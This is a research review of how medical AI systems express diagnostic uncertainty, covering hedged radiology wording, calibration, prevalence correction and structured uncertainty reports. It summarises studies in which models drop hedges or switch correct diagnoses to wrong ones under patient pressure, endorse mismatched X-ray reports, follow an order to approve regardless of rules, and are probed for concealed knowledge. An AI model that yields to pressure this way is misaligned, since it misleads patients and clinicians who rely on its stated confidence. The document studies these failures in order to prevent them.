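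The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B toward higher or lower confidence. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This is direct causal evidence, but part of the result was built into the design. The researchers found the steering direction by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases in which it barely did, so the direction probably included a tendency to answer as well as confidence.

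Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence and its answer probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after accounting for the other. They conclude that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal state. There may therefore be no single number that represents a model's belief about whether a patient has pneumonia.

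These results suggest a practical check for medical chatbots. After the patient has pressed for "likely", the researcher could ask the chatbot to choose between recommending a CT scan and waiting. If its choices still match those it makes at 40%, the pressure may have changed little besides the wording. If they match those at 60%, the pressure has affected its advice too, and correcting the wording alone would not be enough.

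### X-rays paired with the wrong reports

*Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) provides the closest evidence from radiology. It tested four models that read images, using chest X-rays paired with either the right report or a wrong one. The wrong reports included abnormal reports for normal X-rays and normal reports for abnormal X-rays, and some were chosen to closely resemble the right report. Each model had to decide whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No user argued for an answer, so the study tested whether the models defer to a written report, not whether they defer to a person.

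None of the models ever answered "contradicts" in the main test. The ranges below cover the three kinds of wrong pair.

| Model | "Supports" | "Inconclusive" | "Contradicts" | No valid verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21–39% | 0% | 0% | 61–79% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49–74% | 0% | 0% | 26–51% |
| InternVL2-8B | 79–99% | 0.4–15% | 0% | 0–6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99–100% | 0–0.8% | 0% | 0% |

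Eldagla and colleagues argue that the models were uncertain, rather than concealing the mismatch after detecting it. They offer three main tests as evidence.

The researchers first trained probes to separate right pairs from wrong ones. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.638 to 0.654, where 0.5 is chance. BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, scored 0.53 to 0.60 without a probe. The researchers conclude that the models' internal states reflected the conflict.

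However, a probe could have achieved the same score without any information from the X-ray. The wrong pairs contained 481 normal reports and 257 abnormal ones. The 738 right pairs appear to consist of the same X-rays with their true reports, so 257 of those reports would be normal and 481 abnormal. A classifier that called every normal report a mismatch would catch 65% of the wrong pairs and falsely flag 35% of the right ones, which gives an AUC of 0.65. The probes may therefore have detected only whether the report was normal. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the work still needs a test with the text alone.

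The other two tests used only InternVL2-8B. In one, the researchers steered the model along the average difference between wrong and right pairs. "Inconclusive" verdicts rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, "supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1%, and "contradicts" stayed at zero. The percentages fit a sample of 59 pairs, which would mean "inconclusive" rose from 5 verdicts to 10. If the pairs used to find the steering direction had the same imbalance as those used for the probes, the direction may also have represented normal reports more than conflict. The lack of "contradicts" verdicts would then be weak evidence about whether the model represented a contradiction internally without stating it.

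The forced choice is better evidence that InternVL2-8B had hardly any hidden ability to spot mismatched pairs. Without the "inconclusive" option, it answered "contradicts" for 3.0% of normal X-rays paired with abnormal reports and for none of the other mismatched pairs, but also for 1.3% of the matched pairs.

The evidence that the model was uncertain is weaker. An uncertain model should spread its probability more widely over possible outputs when the report is wrong, but a measure of this spread did not distinguish wrong pairs from right ones. The model's attention to the image was slightly lower in wrong pairs, but this is only a correlation. Qwen2-VL also seems unlikely to have been hedging, since it endorsed at least 99% of the wrong reports.

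A simpler explanation is that the models couldn't read the X-rays well enough to notice the conflict. The researchers did not check whether the models could tell normal from abnormal X-rays without a report, and all four models date from 2023 or 2024. Poor image reading is a plausible explanation for newer models too, since GPT-5.5 named the right finding in fewer than a third of X-rays in an earlier test. For InternVL2-8B, the results make a concealed answer unlikely, but they don't show that the model was uncertain. If it failed to see the conflict, neither a better readout nor an instruction to be honest would help.

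### Does training reward confident wording?

Preference training is a popular explanation for wording that is firmer than the model's belief. In this training, people compare replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Ulmer and colleagues cite a study of reward models, which predict these preferences and score replies during training. The reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. A model trained this way could learn to drop "possible" without changing its estimate, which would fit the tendency of paraphrases to sound more certain than their sources.

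Some comparisons between models support this. Zhang and colleagues found that the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models had an average calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models, which lack this further training. But instruction tuning usually starts with example replies before any preference training, and those examples could teach the same habit. Emphatic phrases outnumbered hedges in three of the four collections of examples that Ulmer and colleagues examined. They also cite research in which preference training improved the calibration of models' stated percentages, so preference training may affect words and numbers differently.

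Preference training also can't explain everything that moves stated confidence. The three models that became more confident after praise, criticism or irrelevant remarks appear to have been base models, which haven't had preference training. A reward for confident wording can't explain why a patient can get a model to lower its wording from "likely" to "possible", although a reward for agreement might.

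In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, training with a changed reward reduced deference to a suggested wrong answer by 15 to 17 percentage points in five models, but reduced yielding to "Are you sure?" by only 0 to 4 points. This difference fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that the two kinds of pressure act through different components. The results show that rewards can reduce deference, but not that rewards caused it.

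A more direct test would follow one model through its training. Olmo 3's developers have published versions from successive training stages. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text already shortened the model's reasoning before preference training. Researchers could have each version paraphrase the same X-ray sentences. If the paraphrases expressed more certainty only after preference training, that would strongly support the popular explanation.

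### The missing experiments on reports

When a model rewrites a report, its own estimate of pneumonia may not matter, because its task is to convey the radiologist's. In the rewriting experiments on scientific claims, a model's belief about a claim did not predict which way it shifted the certainty. Its belief about what the radiologist meant is more relevant. After a model has turned "possible pneumonia" into "likely pneumonia", a researcher could show it the original again and ask how certain the radiologist sounded. If it answered "about 50%", that would suggest it understood the hedge but failed to preserve it. An answer of "about 75%" would suggest that it had misread the hedge and would repeat the error if asked to fill in a probability.

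Nobody seems to have measured the hedge, the answer probability and the internal activity for the same finding before and after a user pressures the model in a conversation about a report. Researchers could measure all three in an open model. They would also need neutral conversations of the same length, to check that the probe still works after several turns, and some real evidence, such as a fever, to check that each measure moves when it should. Outside researchers can't see the internal activity of most commercial chatbots, so they would have to rely mainly on repeated answers and on choices such as whether to recommend a scan.

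## Building a report that states uncertainty in fixed fields

For each finding, a structured uncertainty report has fixed fields that record where the probability came from and which patients it applies to. Readers need this information as well as the model's latest percentage, because pressure from a user may change the model's internal estimate as well as its wording.

### One entry, field by field

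Here is an entry for the invented chest X-ray with the patchy opacity:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Pneumonia, meaning pneumonia that a CT scan would confirm |
| Location | Right lung base |
| Probability | 40% (range 30–50%) |
| Lexicon term | "Possible" |
| Source of the number | Image classifier, version 3, using this X-ray only |
| Calibrated on | 1,000 adults from one emergency department, 30% with pneumonia |
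| Revisions | None |

The finding needs a definition because researchers count pneumonia in different ways. In *External validation of risk scores and multivariate models*, Ebell, Merenstein and colleagues (2026) counted patients as having pneumonia if they had a doctor's diagnosis, an abnormal chest X-ray or both. Using CT scans would give a different total. The location lets a program catch a report that puts the pneumonia on the right in one section and on the left in another.

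The report stores the probability and the lexicon term in separate fields so that rounding to the nearest term doesn't change the probability. In the earlier rewrite, the radiologist's 40% became "about 50%" because that was the closest level in the lexicon. Here the entry keeps the 40%, and software can pick the term from the number so that the two always match. For an old free-text report, the scale by Rabaey and colleagues could supply a probability, but the source field should then record that the number came from the wording and not from outcomes.

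Suppose the patient now reports a fever. The revision field gains a line with the new probability (57%), the reason, the calculation and the name of the person who approved it. The original 40% stays visible. The term is still "possible", because 57% is closer to 50% than to 75%. The source field shows whether the classifier had already used the patient's notes, including the fever. If it had, doubling the odds would count the fever twice.

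Each finding gets its own entry, and the percentages in a report need not add up to 100, because a patient can have both pneumonia and an underlying mass. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* describes a similar design from Xylemed, in which software also logs the version of every model and template and every edit a user makes. The company has published the design without clinical results.

### Three sources for the number

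The easiest source of a probability is the model that writes the report. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) points out that users can get a confidence figure from a model without access to its internal activity, but that these figures are poorly calibrated unless the model has had further training. Repeated sampling estimates the probability from many answers by the same model, which multiplies the computation needed. An external probability comes from a component that doesn't see the conversation, such as an image classifier that scores X-rays for a fixed list of findings.

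Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared several methods on the chest X-ray reports that their small MedGemma model wrote:

| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Correlation with report quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own statement, before training | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Agreement among repeated reports | 0.436 | 0.333 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| Model's own statement, after training | 0.106 | 0.431 |

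Repeated sampling did better than the untrained model's own statement, but training helped much more. All these scores rate the report, so none of them is a probability of disease.

Sampling also fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, 2026) asked eight open models questions about medical images, 20 times each. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 60.5% of the time, but its repeated answers agreed so often that its average confidence was 94.3%. All eight models were overconfident, and the larger ones were no better calibrated than the smaller ones. The models' stated confidence was generally even less well calibrated than the confidence measured by sampling.

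*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) reports that in text-based medical consultations, stated confidence followed accuracy more consistently than sampling-based estimates did across models and datasets. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result above because the test measured whether confidence and accuracy rose together as the model learned more about the patient, which can happen even when all the stated confidence values are far too high.

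Another reason to distrust a writing model's probability is that the model may not be using the X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes tests in which some systems never changed an answer when researchers altered the X-ray. A probability from such a system reflects only the question and what usually appears in reports.

*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) uses an external probability. An image classifier scores each finding, and a separate language model checks whether the report agrees with the score. A hospital could replace the classifier without rebuilding the checker, though it would have to test the thresholds again. The researchers have tested only whether the checker can spot mismatches, using reports paired with other patients' images. They haven't tested whether its warnings help clinicians.

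An external probability is best for a report that a patient will discuss with a chatbot, because nothing the patient types can reach the classifier and change the number. The number will still be wrong if the classifier is poor.

### Calibrating each source on held-out cases

None of the three raw outputs should go straight into the report. The hospital first needs X-rays that played no part in training the model, from patients whose diagnosis is known. It runs each method on all of them and looks up how many patients with similar outputs had pneumonia. The invented results below show why the raw outputs can't be compared directly:

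| Source | Raw output for this patient | Held-out patients with a similar output | Had pneumonia | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own statement | "80%" | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Repeated sampling | "Yes" in 14 of 20 answers | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Image classifier | Score of 0.62 | 120 | 48 | 40% |

In practice, statisticians fit a curve through all the cases instead of looking up each group. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. The hospital then has to check the curve on other patients, because any curve will look accurate on the cases it was fitted to.

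Such corrections work well on average. Using Platt scaling on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Byun and colleagues cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions. No change of prompt reduced the error nearly as much. But the corrected scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before, because Platt scaling preserves their order. If a model gives a healthy patient a 90% probability of disease and a sick one 70%, calibration may change these to 50% and 30%, but the healthy patient still has the higher probability. The researchers improved the order only by adding new information, such as how much an answer changed when they altered the image.

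Calibration also holds only under the test conditions. If the hospital calibrated the model's stated certainty on single questions, the calibration curve doesn't apply to a percentage the model produces after ten turns of argument.

### When the disease is more or less common

The 40% in the invented entry comes from an emergency department where 30% of patients had pneumonia. In a family practice where 10% have it, the same X-ray should give a lower number. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) sets out the standard correction, which in odds is:

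new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new population ÷ odds in the old population)

The old odds are 2 to 3, or 0.667. The odds of pneumonia are 1 to 9 (0.111) in the family practice and 3 to 7 (0.429) in the emergency department. The new odds are 0.667 × 0.111 ÷ 0.429, or 0.173, which is a probability of about 15%. The correction assumes that pneumonia looks the same in both places and only its frequency differs.

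That assumption often fails. Ebell and colleagues tested older pneumonia scores on 718 American outpatients with coughs, of whom 29 (4%) had pneumonia. One of the scores, which counts five signs such as fever and a fast pulse, was developed in emergency patients, about 15% of whom had pneumonia. The third column below shows their results with the correction applied.

| Signs present | Pneumonia in the original patients | Corrected for the outpatients | Observed in the outpatients |
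|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 0.9% | 3.0% (14 of 463) |
| 2 | 10.8% | 2.9% | 8.2% (8 of 98) |
| 3 | 22.0% | 6.5% | 4.3% (2 of 46) |

The uncorrected score greatly overstates the risk for patients with three signs, but the corrected score understates it for the much larger groups with one or two signs. Across all the outpatients, the corrected figures predict about 11 cases of pneumonia instead of 29. The original patients and the outpatients evidently differed in more than prevalence. For example, doctors had ordered X-rays for all the original patients but not for all the outpatients.

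Some methods estimate the new prevalence from the model's own outputs, without confirmed diagnoses, which is risky. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested one on a program that identifies dividing cells, using images from an unfamiliar scanner. The program's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cells and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.725 to 0.552. The scanner had changed how often the program reported a dividing cell, and the method wrongly treated this as a change in how common dividing cells were. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) also warns that the method is not guaranteed to find the right prevalence if the model is already miscalibrated.

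A hospital that adopts the classifier should therefore confirm the diagnosis in a sample of its own patients and recalibrate. Until then, the entry should state that the number comes from a different population.

### Why the most likely label is not enough

Some findings fall into categories that exclude one another, as in BI-RADS, the system for breast imaging. It is tempting to store only the most likely category. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, use an invented mammogram to show what this can hide. A model gives a 70% probability to category 3 ("probably benign") and 30% to category 4A ("low suspicion"). In their example, 1% of category 3 findings and 6% of category 4A findings are cancer. The patient's risk is the average of the two, weighted by the probabilities:

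risk = sum over categories of (probability of the category × risk within it)

Here the cancer risk is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.5%. Of 1,000 such mammograms, about 700 would belong in category 3, with 7 cancers, and 300 in category 4A, with 18. The most likely label is category 3, "probably benign", but the risk is above that category's 2% ceiling. It stays above 2% until the model assigns category 3 a probability of at least 80%.

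The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are right and that the patient's image contains no further information about cancer once her category is known. If a category 3 finding has an unusually worrying edge, the 1% average is too low for her, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If the risks within the categories are off by half a percentage point, her risk could be anywhere from 2% to 3%, so it may not exceed the ceiling. Humpherys and Jones also caution against relabelling the mammogram as 4A, since BI-RADS categories are judgements about images rather than bins for a computed risk.

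The risk depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other conditions, so a confidence score beside the label wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose three conditions carry risks of 1%, 2% and 90%, and a model assigns 70% probability to the first. The overall risk is 1.3% if the other 30% goes to the second condition, but 27.7% if it goes to the third.

Correcting for prevalence can change the most likely category, even with the same image and model. If the mammogram model comes from a clinic where categories 3 and 4A occur in a ratio of 90 to 10, and a second clinic has a ratio of 60 to 40, the correction for the second clinic lowers the probability of category 3 from 70% to 28% and raises that of 4A from 30% to 72%. Category 4A becomes the most likely, and the risk rises to 4.6%.

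An entry for such a finding should therefore give the probability of every category. If there is room for only some of them, the entry should state how much probability it leaves out and not rescale the rest to 100%. In another of the paper's examples, a patient with chest pain has a 70% chance of a harmless cause and a 30% chance of one of three dangerous ones, which makes the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days 5.6%. If a form lists only the harmless causes and rescales their probabilities to 100%, the risk appears to be 0.1%. If the form instead shows that 30% is missing, a reader who knows the risks of the omitted conditions can work out that the patient's risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%.

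All these figures are hypothetical, so they show that a correct label can mislead but not how often. A hospital could also keep the label and measure how many findings with that label prove to be cancer. This would give the right average risk for the group but still hide differences between patients.

### How large a shift matters

A test of rewriting or steering needs a tolerance, the largest change in probability that still counts as a pass. One way to set it is to work out how large a change would alter what a doctor does.

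de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review the usual method. Let H be the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease and B the benefit of treating someone who does. Without further tests, treatment is worthwhile above this probability:

treatment threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

If a test is available, a doctor should order it only when the result could change the decision. That gives a lower and an upper limit:

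lower limit = (1 − specificity) × H ÷ [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

upper limit = specificity × H ÷ [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Suppose the benefit of treating real pneumonia (B) is four times the harm of needless antibiotics (H), so B is 4 and H is 1. The treatment threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. For a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the lower limit is 0.2 ÷ 3.8, or about 5%, and the upper limit is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 67%. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of pneumonia is below 5%, test if it is between 5% and 67%, and treat without testing if it is above 67%. The range for testing is narrower if the test is expensive or harmful.

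For outpatients with suspected pneumonia, Ebell and colleagues used published limits of 10% for testing and 40% for treatment. Doctors might use other limits for a CT scan after an X-ray, but these will serve as an illustration:

| Correct probability | Stated after the rewrite | Shift | Lexicon term | Doctor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 35 points | "possible" to "unlikely" | Test or treat, then neither |
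| 75% | 50% | 25 points | "probable" to "possible" | Treat both times |
| 12% | 8% | 4 points | "unlikely" both times | Test, then nothing |
| 15% | 35% | 20 points | "unlikely" to "less likely" | Test both times |

The tolerance is the distance to the nearest limit in the direction of the shift. At 25%, the stated probability could move 15 points either way without changing the doctor's decision. At 12%, it could fall by only two points, so a four-point drop matters more than the 25-point shift in the second row. A check that compared lexicon terms would miss that drop.

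Crossing a limit can't be the only criterion. In the last row, the doctor orders a test either way, so the shift looks harmless. But if the patient then develops a fever that doubles the odds, the correct 15% becomes 26% and the inflated 35% becomes 52%. The doctor would then prescribe antibiotics, although the correct estimate calls for another test. A hospital should therefore also cap the size of any unexplained shift, perhaps at ten points. If a model's answers normally vary by five points, a 12% estimate could fall below the 10% limit, so the entry should state that it is close to a decision point.

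The right tolerance depends on the patient and the disease. One study that de Rooij and colleagues review estimated that doctors' threshold for treating tuberculosis in hospital patients with HIV was 79.6% for stable patients and 3.4% for unstable ones, because delay is far more dangerous for someone who is very ill. In several surveys, doctors put the threshold for treating tuberculosis at 20% to 50%, far above the figure of about 2% to 3% calculated from harms and benefits. For lung nodules, *Balancing Early Detection and Biopsy Risks in Sub-centimeter Lung Nodules* cites risk groups of under 5%, 5% to 65% and over 65%. A report that moved a nodule's cancer risk from 4% to 8% would still use the word "unlikely", but the patient might need different follow-up.

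### What current systems produce

No system in these studies fills in the whole entry. UR2-MLLM, the report generator that learns radiologists' hedges, comes closest on the wording. Chen and colleagues first trained it on about 101,000 chest X-rays with hedged phrases linked to the relevant parts of the image. They then gave it about 1,900 worked examples, and in about 1,300 of these a hedge prompts another look at the region concerned. Finally, they rewarded it when the region it chose matched what it wrote.

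The model's reports contain hedges but no probabilities, and the hedges differ from radiologists'. "Appears" occurs 2.03 times per thousand words in the radiologists' reports and 8.11 times in the model's. For "suggestive of", the rates are 0.49 and 4.74. A reader who learned from radiologists what "appears" means can't assume it means the same in the model's reports.

The model's second looks are also only loosely related to real doubt. It looked again in 51.6% of test cases and caught 64.3% of those that needed it, compared with about 52% if the same number of cases had been chosen at random. In an example that the paper presents as a success, the model's reasoning describes a mass that appears consistent with a tumour, rejects that interpretation after a second look, and then raises concern about lung cancer anyway. The final report doesn't mention the mass, so a reader wouldn't know that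 the model's reasoning had described one. The researchers suggest that radiologists' confidence ratings or calibrated probabilities could be a better trigger for second looks than hedging words.

*Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran, 2026) describes a system that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans and calculates an interval that should contain the true volume of each part of the tumour 90% of the time. For each of the three parts, the interval contained the true volume in 66 of 73 test patients (90.4%). The system then divides the interval's width by the estimated volume, so an estimate of 20 ml with an interval of 15 to 25 ml has a relative width of 50%. Relative widths below 35% count as high confidence, 35% to 60% as moderate and anything above as low. GPT-4o receives the scan, the outline, the interval and the confidence level, with an instruction to write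 more cautiously when confidence is low.

A radiologist who didn't know which reports had used the intervals rated how well each report's hedging matched the width of the intervals. The average rose from 2.1 out of 5 without intervals to 4.6 with them, and factual accuracy rose from 3.8 to 4.8. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from ten cases and one rater. The hedging score without intervals was also bound to be low, because GPT-4o wasn't given the widths its hedging was supposed to match. The result mainly shows that a model can follow an instruction to match its wording to a given confidence level. The intervals describe a tumour's size, not whether the patient has one, so the method would need a different kind of number for "possible pneumonia".

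### Reader burden and false precision

A report with six findings and seven fields for each has 42 fields, which few radiologists would fill in by hand. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* attributes earlier failures of structured reporting to excessive data entry and interrupted dictation, and proposes that software extract the fields from what the radiologist dictates. The software could also add the source, population and version number. The radiologist would then need to confirm just the finding, location and probability, and only for findings that are in doubt.

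A number already on the screen may influence the person meant to check it. Humpherys and Jones cite a mammography experiment in which BI-RADS suggestions labelled as coming from AI swayed radiologists even when the suggestions were wrong. Asking for the radiologist's estimate before showing the classifier's would reduce this effect but take more time.

The doctor who ordered the X-ray needs only one line in the impression: "Possible pneumonia at the right lung base (about 40%)." The rest of the seven fields can sit behind a link. Many doctors copy the impression into their notes, so the number has to be in that line and not only in the linked record.

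Percentages can suggest more accuracy than they have. The invented 40% rests on 48 cases of pneumonia among 120 similar patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 49%. Printing "41.3%" would be misleading, and rounding to the nearest five points is better. The stored record should keep the unrounded figure, because rounding 12% to 10% would put a patient right at the limit for testing. Very coarse scales also hide small differences. The 0-to-10 confidence scale that Bani-Harouni and colleagues used moves in steps of ten percentage points, too large to show the four-point shift in the table above.

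The range needs a short explanation too. "30–50%" expresses the hospital's uncertainty about the rate of pneumonia among similar patients, but a patient might think it means that the illness is mild or that 50% is the worst case. Humpherys and Jones recommend testing whether users understand such numbers and what they decide to do with them, not just which display they prefer.

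## Testing whether structured uncertainty is harder to corrupt

The structured entry for the invented X-ray gives pneumonia a probability of 40%, the term "possible" and a named source for the number. There are four reasons to expect it to hold up better than the words "possible pneumonia" when a model rewrites the report or a patient argues about it:

1. Fixed terms leave less room for drift. With only five permitted phrases, a model can't pass through "may represent" and "suggestive of" on its way to "consistent with".
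2. Numbers make changes visible. Any reader or program can see that 60% differs from 40%, while readers disagree about whether "suspicious for" is stronger than "may represent".
3. Calibration provides a standard. Outcomes can show whether a stated 60% was too high.
4. An external probability is out of the user's reach. An image classifier that never receives the conversation can't respond to it.

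Of the four measures, only the external probability would stop a user from changing the number at all. Fixed terms might limit how far the stated certainty can shift, while numbers and calibration can only help someone notice a shift. A hospital could adopt any one of these measures alone, so each needs its own evidence.

### Fixed terms

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional appeals affect models' decisions differently in free text and in JSON, a format with named fields. Eight models applied written rules to loan applications, grade appeals and medical triage. Some cases included a distressed plea that was irrelevant under the rules, and others a neutral passage of about the same length. With the pleas, the approval rate was 0.8 percentage points lower in free text and 0.5 points lower in JSON, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

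This result doesn't show that structure helps, but it is only weak evidence that structure doesn't help, because the pleas had so little effect that there was almost nothing for JSON to prevent. A plain order to approve regardless of the rules had a much larger effect, raising approvals by 47 to 70 points in seven of the eight models, apparently in the JSON format.

Precise criteria may matter more than the format. Chun and Elkins also tested three borderline cases. In one, a loan applicant who only just met the numerical limits was approved every time, with or without a plea. In another, a student whose appeal depended on whether 40% of an assignment was "substantial progress" gained 8.2 points from pleading. That gain could be due to chance, because the interval runs from −1.5 to 17.9 and the estimate was the largest of many comparisons. If the effect is real, it suggests that lexicons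 are vulnerable too, since a word like "possible" is closer to "substantial progress" than to a credit score of 680.

Fixed answer options also seem to help more against a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", than against a stated opposing opinion. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed the same conversations to 11 recent commercial models, changing only the user's remark or the answer format. Most questions were about whether an action in a short story was morally wrong. Fixed options reduced the effect of a bare challenge by 33 percentage points more than they reduced the effect of an opposing opinion. For example, if they removed 20% of the opinion's effect, they would remove 53% of the challenge's. A patient who insists on pneumonia would then sway a chatbot limited to a fixed list of terms more than a patient who only asks whether it is sure.

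The answer options can also add bias. With yes-or-no questions, pressure pushed the models toward "no" however the researchers phrased the question. Under pressure, a model might therefore lean toward ruling out pneumonia if the form asks "Pneumonia present?" and toward reporting it if the form asks "Pneumonia absent?"

An opposing opinion changed a model's answer about 40 percentage points more often when its repeated answers to the question had been split than when they had all agreed. Hedged findings are the medical equivalent of split answers, so a lexicon will probably protect them least, even though they need it most.

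A lexicon also changes the size of the errors, hiding some large shifts in the estimate and exaggerating some tiny ones. With Sloan Kettering's terms, a move from 40% to 60% leaves "possible" in place, while a move from 62% to 63% changes the term to "probable", which looks like a jump of 25 points.

### Numbers

A change from 40% to 60% is easy to see, but it isn't always a sign of pressure. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measured how models revise probabilities after reading new information. When the researchers gave locally run models the same prompt twice, the two answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average. In the same models, 16% to 29% of the informative sentences left the stated probability unchanged. The researchers suggest that models favour a few round numbers, so rounding may hide small revisions. A program that checked for changes in a model's stated probability would therefore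 raise false alarms and miss some real changes in the model's estimate.

The number can also stay still while the advice changes. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, crossed real evidence with pressure in 36 scenarios from 12 fields, including healthcare. Each scenario had four versions: evidence alone, pressure alone, both and neither. The pressure came from someone with a stake in the answer, such as a manager, who added no relevant facts. The models gave a probability, chose whether to support a claim, oppose it or remain uncertain, and recommended an action on a five-level scale. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the results were:

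| Response | Effect of evidence (95% interval) | Effect of pressure (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, in points | 5.6 (−2.1 to 10.1) | 0.6 (−2.6 to 3.6) |
| Support, uncertain or oppose | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) |
| Recommended action | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.30) |

The last two rows use a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means every response moved in the favoured direction. Pressure changed Qwen's recommendation but barely changed its probability. A medical report with this pattern would still say "40%" but advise antibiotics more firmly. Llama-3.1-8B moved its probability 8.6 points away from what the user wanted and kept its recommendations about the same. Qwen's pattern may therefore not be common.

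Asking a model to rate its confidence can make its answer easier to overturn. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six models on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. Another model wrote up to four persuasive messages in favour of the wrong answer. After each message, the researchers asked the question again separately and read the answer from the model's output probabilities. They defined robustness as the percentage of questions on which the model had not switched from the right answer to the wrong one after four messages. They then repeated the experiment, but had the model also rate its confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer.

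The ratings lowered average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o mini's robustness fell by 18.7 points on average, and Qwen 2.5-72B became less robust under every persuasion strategy on every question set. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2-3B mostly improved, although Llama had been so easy to persuade (3.5% robustness on average) that its score had little room to fall.

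Results on the medical questions were less one-sided. The published averages imply that robustness fell in three models and rose in the other three. Under the basic form of persuasion, Qwen 2.5-72B's robustness fell from 17.2% to 9.8%, while Mistral 7B's rose from 4.7% to 28.1%. All six models are also old, and their ratings expressed confidence in an answer rather than the probability of a disease. The study is good evidence that adding a self-stated number is not a safeguard, but weaker evidence that the number does harm in medicine.

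Other results also indicate that self-stated scores can move. Manoranjan and colleagues collected ranked diagnoses with confidence ratings, and simulated patients still overturned many of the diagnoses. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that changing a model's instructions or questions can alter the numerical confidence it states.

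A number may be harder to shift when the reasoning behind it is shown. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems and inserted prepared answers into the conversation as if the model had written them. Pressure made it abandon a correct answer 17 to 32 points more often when the inserted text gave only the value and the conclusion, but 4 to 6 points more often when it included every step. This would be a reason to include the full calculation in a revision field. However, a derivation with a planted mistake also made the model more likely to keep the wrong answer when challenged, so a stored calculation could make a chatbot defend an error. The benefit for correct answers was also unclear on a fresh set of problems.

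### Calibration before and after a conversation

A conversation can change a model's numbers but not the patients' diagnoses, so an earlier calibration check doesn't apply to the new numbers. Suppose a model was perfectly calibrated for two groups of 50 patients:

| Situation | Estimate for 50 patients, 30 with pneumonia | Estimate for 50 patients, 10 with pneumonia | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
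| Before any conversation | 60% | 20% | 0 points |
| Every patient insists on having pneumonia | 80% | 40% | 20 points |
| Every estimate drifts to the middle | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

In the second row, good calibration before the conversation did not keep the model calibrated afterwards. The third row is a bigger problem for the argument because a calibration audit would miss the corruption. Every patient's estimate has moved by 20 points, but 40 of the 100 patients given a 40% chance have pneumonia, so the model still passes. To find the corruption, the hospital would have to compare each patient's estimate with the original.

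Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured the kind of failure in the second row. They asked Llama-3.1-8B trivia questions, then sent one message that tried to persuade it to change its answer. Its calibration error rose from 6.4 points to 26.4, mostly through overconfidence. The rise was smaller for some other models, such as Gemma 2 9B, which went from 10.2 to 15.5. Across three question sets, Llama switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence increased.

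Calibration can also deteriorate without an opponent. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's calibration error nearly doubled, to 0.629, as it built on its own earlier answers over five turns. The sample seems to have been small, and the error followed a different pattern in each model, so the change matters more than the exact figure.

Calibrating confidence estimates on conversations helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity, using dialogues that included persuasion. For Llama on trivia, the error was 5.0 points before the persuasive message and 2.3 points after it. A hospital could do the same with an open medical model if the training conversations resembled those of its patients. But the network only estimates whether the model's current answer is right. If a patient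 persuades the model to switch to a wrong diagnosis, a well-calibrated score will be low, which is a useful warning but won't restore the earlier diagnosis.

### What a locked number leaves exposed

If software inserts the image classifier's 40% into the report, and the chatbot can display the number but can't edit it, the patient can't change the number by insisting. But nobody seems to have tested whether protecting the number also protects the patient's understanding of the report. At least four other things can still change.

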